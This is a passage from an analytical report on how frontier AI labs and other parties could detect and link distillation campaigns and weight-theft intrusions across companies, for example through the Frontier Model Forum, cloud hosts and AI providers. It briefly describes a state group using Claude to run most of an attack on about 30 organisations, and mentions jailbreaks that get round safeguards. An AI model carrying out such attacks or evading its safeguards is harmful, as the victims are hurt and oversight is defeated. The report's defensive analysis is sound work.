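| | Distillation | Weight theft | Effect on matching across labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs worth attacking | At least two for each of the six companies | Possibly only one | No match between labs if there is only one |
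| Customer interface | Every request passes through one | The thief can avoid it | Removes most of the records that labs now compare |
| Accounts | About 24,000 in Anthropic's February cases | Perhaps one administrator's | Far fewer traits to match |
| Volume | Millions of separate requests | A few large files | Far fewer events to match |
| Need to return | For each new model or skill | At most for each new model | Somewhat fewer chances |
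| Duration | 45 days in Alibaba's campaign | Days to more than a year | Little or none |

The number of labs matters most because training data can come from many models. The agencies say the Chinese companies tried to copy the best features of each US model. A company can put Claude's answers about programming and Gemini's answers about mathematics in the same training set, so a second source is still useful. The weights of two models with different architectures are hard to combine, so a state might stop after stealing the best model.

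A distiller also has to open accounts, pay for them and send requests that the developer can record. Resellers and cloud platforms hide some of this information from the developer, but they have their own customer records. A thief with an administrator's password doesn't need a customer account. The developer may still have a record of who opened the weight files, but it would be in internal logs that look different from customer data, so systems that labs build to compare suspicious customers would not find this thief.

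The number of accounts matters because each one gives the actor another chance to make a mistake. Suppose each account independently has a one-in-1,000 chance of revealing a detail that the actor also revealed at another lab, such as a reused payment card. Then 24,000 accounts would produce 24 matches on average. An intruder using three stolen accounts would have about a 0.3% chance of producing even one.

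Real accounts are not independent, because one operator creates many of them in the same way. If the 24,000 accounts came in 100 batches, and either all the accounts in a batch revealed a trait or none did, the chance of at least one match would be only about 10%, which is still roughly 30 times the intruder's chance. The intruder might leave more revealing traits per account, such as malware, but a careful one would change those for each lab.

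Distillation can involve less data than weight theft. If each of Alibaba's 28.8 million exchanges contained 8 kilobytes of text (an invented figure), the total would be about 230 gigabytes, and two terabytes of weights would be almost nine times as much. A developer watching outgoing data might therefore find a weight thief more easily than a distiller, but one large transfer from Alder gives Birch very little to search for. Distillation gives labs much more to compare because it involves millions of separate requests with repeated wording and timing.

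Distillers and weight thieves differ less in their need to return for newer models. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. A stolen model becomes outdated within months, so a state that wanted to stay near the frontier would have to steal again. If another lab had taken the lead, the state might target that lab next, and the two labs would then have evidence to compare. But the state could copy each model once, with new tools each time, whereas a distiller keeps sending requests throughout its campaign.

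Duration does not explain the difference either. The BRICKSTORM intruders went undetected for an average of 393 days, almost nine times as long as Alibaba's reported campaign lasted. But an intruder can be inactive for most of that time, while a distiller has to keep sending requests to get data.

Distillation can also be noticed afterwards, because a company that distils a model usually wants to sell or publish the result, which outsiders can then examine. After DeepSeek released an updated version of R1 in 2025, independent experts alleged that it had distilled parts of Gemini, according to FDD. They did not need Google's logs to suspect this. By contrast, a state that used stolen weights only for its own hacking would not have to show the model to anyone.

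This evidence does not show whether the same companies, or anyone in the Chinese government who supports them, have also tried to break into a lab. The agencies describe the six companies as misusing customer access, not as breaking into internal networks or stealing weights. Anthropic's account of its three is similar. If a lab found one of these companies' traits in its internal systems, that would be much more serious evidence than any published so far, but the lab would still need to check whether the trait belonged to the company or to a reseller that others also used.

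## Who could put the evidence from several labs together

Somebody has to see evidence from both Alder and Birch to recognise the same actor at both. Labs that compare distillation campaigns can each check their own customer records, but the traces of an intrusion are more scattered, and email companies, cloud hosts and suppliers hold many of them.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The labs exchange their distillation data through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that AI developers founded in 2023. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), by the forum's director, lists six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They include all three developers that meet the strict definition of "frontier" and the three cloud companies that host Anthropic's Claude.

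In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share information about flaws in models, dangerous capabilities and threats. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* defines threats as those aimed at accessing frontier models without authorisation or manipulating them, and gives threat actors and cyber-threat indicators as examples. If Alder found a domain that someone had used to try to steal its weights, it could clearly share the domain under this agreement.

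It is less clear whether Alder could share an ordinary phishing email. The agreement covers matters "unique to frontier AI", and every company receives phishing emails. The email would presumably qualify if Alder knew that the sender wanted its weights. But Alder usually will not know, and comparing the email with ones Birch received would be one of the best ways to find out. A strict reading of the agreement therefore excludes many of the weak signals most worth comparing. A suspicious job applicant fits the agreement even less well, because applying under a false name is not unique to AI and is not yet an attempt to reach a model.

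The Frontier Model Forum's later guidance, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), leaves members more room to share information. It argues that voluntary channels suit near-misses and early warning signs better than formal reporting does, and it lets members use shared information to develop indicators of compromise and profiles of threat actors. But it defends the narrow scope and warns against burdening members with "low-value noise". A busy security analyst who had only one odd message from a recruiter would probably not share it.

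Outsiders know little about what the members exchange. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* said it was unclear how the agreement was implemented and used. The Frontier Model Forum reported the following February that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and safety protocols. Its *Progress Update* gives no numbers, and none of these examples is evidence that someone had entered a lab. In the closest public example, which is older, the Forum helped notify researchers at other members about findings in OpenAI's threat intelligence reports, the kind of publication in which OpenAI described the SweetSpecter emails.

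SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, is the most obvious developer outside the Forum. It signed a White House safety commitment in September 2026 under its earlier name, xAI, alongside Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Smaller computing providers that hold copies of weights may also be outside. Suppliers such as Mercor could not easily join, because Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* asks for evidence that a company can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale.

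In February 2026 the Forum announced plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. As of September, Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* listed no announcement that this had begun. The Forum may have started quietly, but SpaceXAI has no publicly known way to receive Alder's list of domains through it.

### The government's proposed centre

A government centre could include the companies that the Forum leaves out. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan proposed an information sharing and analysis centre for AI. Industries such as water, finance and healthcare already have such centres, which collect warnings from companies and pass them to the others. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the AI centre would be the first for a technology instead of an industry, and would share threat information across critical industries. Sharing across industries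 would be useful, since the evidence that exposed NXP's intruders came from an airline.

The centre does not seem to exist yet. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior official at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, described it as a "pre-decisional memo" with no timeline, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. Nobody had publicly reported its launch by early December.

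The administration has meanwhile started other projects that sound similar. An executive order in June 2026 called for an "AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse" to find software flaws and coordinate patches, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reported that the White House announced a group in July in which AI developers and essential services would share information about vulnerabilities. These projects may fix some of the flaws that an intruder would use, but they aren't meant to compare intrusions at different labs.

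A White House AI task force came closer on November 12, when it discussed national standards for how AI developers share cybersecurity information. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, mentions no decision. CISA, the agency that normally sends companies this kind of warning, has had no visible part in the task force, according to Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026).

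### Legal limits on sharing

American companies that share threat evidence rely on a 2015 law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act. It protects them from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share threat indicators with each other or with the government. The law expired in September 2025, and Congress has since renewed it only for short periods, with gaps. The latest extension ends on December 11, 2026. Industry groups want an extension until 2035, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026). But Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, refuses to allow a long renewal without an unrelated provision on free speech, as Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) explains.

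It is uncertain how much sharing would stop if the law expired again. CNAS's *America’s AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026) quotes a legislative staffer's estimate of "maybe an 80 to 90 percent reduction". Michael Daniel, who co-wrote the article and runs an alliance of companies that share threat intelligence, told Roll Call in October that there had not been "too much change" in a year without a long-term law, though the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share. Daniel's experience is better evidence than the staffer's guess, but the law was in force for most of that year. This discouragement may matter more for AI, where most of the useful sharing has not started yet.

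Even if Congress renews the law, it may not cover everything the labs would want to compare. Daniel believes its definitions could cover much of what AI companies need, but wants Congress to add distillation. The law was clearly written for indicators such as malicious domains, but it is more doubtful that it covers an applicant's photograph or phone number, especially if the applicant has not attacked any computer.

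The antitrust worry is also stronger for some kinds of evidence. According to FDD, US regulators stated in 2014 that cooperation on cybersecurity was unlikely to break antitrust law, but made an exception for information that reveals business details or affects prices. A list of domains does neither, but notes about recruiters could be riskier. Labs compete for engineers, and rivals that tell each other who is trying to hire their staff might appear to be agreeing not to poach from each other. A lab could reduce this risk by sharing a recruiter's details only after checking that the recruiter's employer does not exist.

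The Forum says its system complies with antitrust law. Meserole nevertheless asked Congress for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law. The Forum also fears that companies will share less if telling each other about an incident obliges them to report it to a regulator.

### Intelligence agencies

The Forum and the proposed centre both depend on someone at a victim lab noticing something. An intelligence agency with access to the attackers' machines might find a list of targets or an order to enter Birch even if no victim has noticed anything and the attackers use new tools for every lab. Google reportedly got this kind of evidence from one computer in Taiwan in 2010.

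An agency might also see the stolen files arrive, which would establish theft even if the lab had deleted its logs. But an analyst may not recognise two terabytes of numbers as a particular model's weights. A lab could help by giving the agency fingerprints of its weight files, which would not reveal the weights themselves. An intruder could still defeat a simple search for those fingerprints by encrypting the files or splitting them.

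Suppose a friendly agency has a 20% chance of being able to read the actor's machines and, if it can, a 50% chance of warning Birch. Birch then has a 10% chance of being warned, the same as its chance of noticing the intruder itself. In the earlier example with five labs and an actor that rarely reuses its tools, Birch's chance of learning of its intrusion would rise from 11% to about 20%. The other four labs together contribute only about one percentage point of that 20%. The agency's warning would be just as useful if Birch were the only victim.

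The two percentages are invented, and nobody outside the agencies could supply real ones. An agency may be watching the wrong team, particularly if the state uses a contractor for emails and a more careful unit for break-ins. The agency may also keep quiet to protect its access, because if Birch suddenly replaces one laptop, the attackers may work out that somebody is reading their orders.

### Companies that work for several labs

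An email security company can compare the senders and attachments of messages sent to different customers. A match is good evidence of targeting, but the company usually can't see what an intruder does after logging in. It also covers only the labs that buy its product. If Alder used Proofpoint and Birch used Microsoft's filter, the same email could reach both labs on the same morning without either security company seeing both copies.

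Cloud hosts have evidence from much closer to the weights. Depending on which logs a lab has turned on, a host may know who logged in to the lab's account, which stored files they read and how much data left. A host that serves several labs could therefore have evidence of entry and theft in the same format for each. This would make it easier to find an intruder who changes every domain and file but repeats the same steps in the same order.

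But a host sees only its own cloud. Suppose Alder and Birch each keep weights with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and an intruder picks one host at random for each lab. The chance that the same host sees both intrusions is only one in three. An intruder who wanted to avoid a match would choose two different hosts.

Those three companies also develop AI models and investigate attacks.

| Company | Models it develops | Frontier models it hosts for others | What else it can see |
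|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini | Claude | Mandiant's investigations and files that people upload to VirusTotal |
| Microsoft | Its own, outside the strict frontier group | Claude and OpenAI's models | Customers' email and logins, and accounts on LinkedIn, which it owns |
| Amazon | Its own, outside the strict frontier group | Claude | Attempts to use stolen passwords for its cloud |

Google could in principle match intrusions at two frontier developers without outside help. If its cloud staff found an intruder in Anthropic's account, they could search the systems that hold Gemini for the same behaviour. Microsoft could do something similar for OpenAI and Anthropic.

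In practice, each company probably restricts this. Anthropic competes with Google and would not want Google's AI developers to learn how it stores or runs Claude. The barriers that make Anthropic comfortable using Google's cloud could also keep Google's security staff from comparing the two companies' records. As a compromise, a small security team could search both sets of records and pass on only the linking traits. Birch can search for a domain without knowing that it came from Alder.

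These companies also have reasons to say little. If an intruder reached a lab through its cloud host's mistake, the host would be the company best placed to see what happened and the one most embarrassed by the evidence.

### AI providers

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. According to CNAS, Claude did 80 to 90% of the work while people mainly supervised, and Anthropic caught the campaign through its own monitoring.

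The group's instructions to Claude connected all of these targets, even if none of the victims had noticed anything. When a model carries out an attack itself, its provider may also be able to tell from the record of the model's work which organisations the attackers entered.

A state would be foolish to plan a theft of Anthropic's weights with Claude, but it might plan that theft with GPT, or use Claude to plan a theft from OpenAI. It could also divide the work among several providers, as the distillers divided their requests, so that each provider saw only some of the targets. The providers would then have to compare suspicious accounts, as they already do for distillation.

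The providers see nothing if the attackers run an open-weight model themselves. The attackers give up some capability this way, but a team good enough to break into a frontier developer may not need the best model. Distillation makes the problem worse. Meserole warns that when companies openly release distilled models, attackers get some of the original's abilities without its safeguards.

### One false recruiter, three companies

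Suppose that in March an attacker who wants model weights poses as a recruiter called Nina Holt and contacts people at the labs Alder and Birch and at Cedar, an invented contractor that labels data for both.

| Person | What happens | Who has a record |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer at Alder | Receives a LinkedIn message on a personal phone and ignores it | LinkedIn and the engineer |
| A researcher at Birch | Receives a work email with a link to a coding test and deletes it | Birch and its email security company |
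| A manager at Cedar | Finds Holt on LinkedIn, talks to her by phone and runs the test on a work laptop | LinkedIn, the phone company and Cedar |

Alder has no record at all, although Holt approached one of its engineers. Birch has an email that looks like hundreds of others. Cedar has the only malware but probably the smallest security team.

LinkedIn could connect Alder's engineer with Cedar's manager, because both dealt with Holt's account. But it has no particular reason to examine that account, since thousands of real recruiters also contact people at AI companies. LinkedIn's owner, Microsoft, may have Holt's profile in one department and the malware in another if Cedar uses its security software.

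Birch's email security company could search its other customers' messages for the link to the coding test, but it would find nothing at Alder, because the approach there never went through work email. The Frontier Model Forum connects Alder and Birch but not Cedar. It would have nothing to pass on unless the engineer or the researcher reported Holt and their lab then decided that a recruiter is a threat "unique to frontier AI". If there were a government centre that admitted suppliers, it could receive all three reports.

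The three records would most likely be put together through Cedar, which has both labs as customers, so no new institution would be needed. If Cedar finds the malware, its contracts may well require it to tell both labs. They could then search their email for the coding test's domain and ask employees whether they have heard from Nina Holt. Birch would find the deleted email if its archive went back to March, and Alder's engineer might still have the LinkedIn message.

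Whoever receives the first report should pass it on immediately. Suppose the engineer and the researcher would each report Holt unprompted 20% of the time, and Cedar would find the malware 10% of the time. If these chances are independent, at least one report arrives in 42% of cases, but two or more arrive in only about 7%. A coordinator who waited for a second report before warning anyone would miss most of the chances to find a match. Circulating every suspicious name would produce many false alarms, but searching an email archive for a name takes little time.

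Together, all three records would establish that one actor had targeted both labs and entered Cedar. The malware might also have stolen the manager's passwords, so Alder and Birch would still need to examine every login from Cedar's accounts since March.
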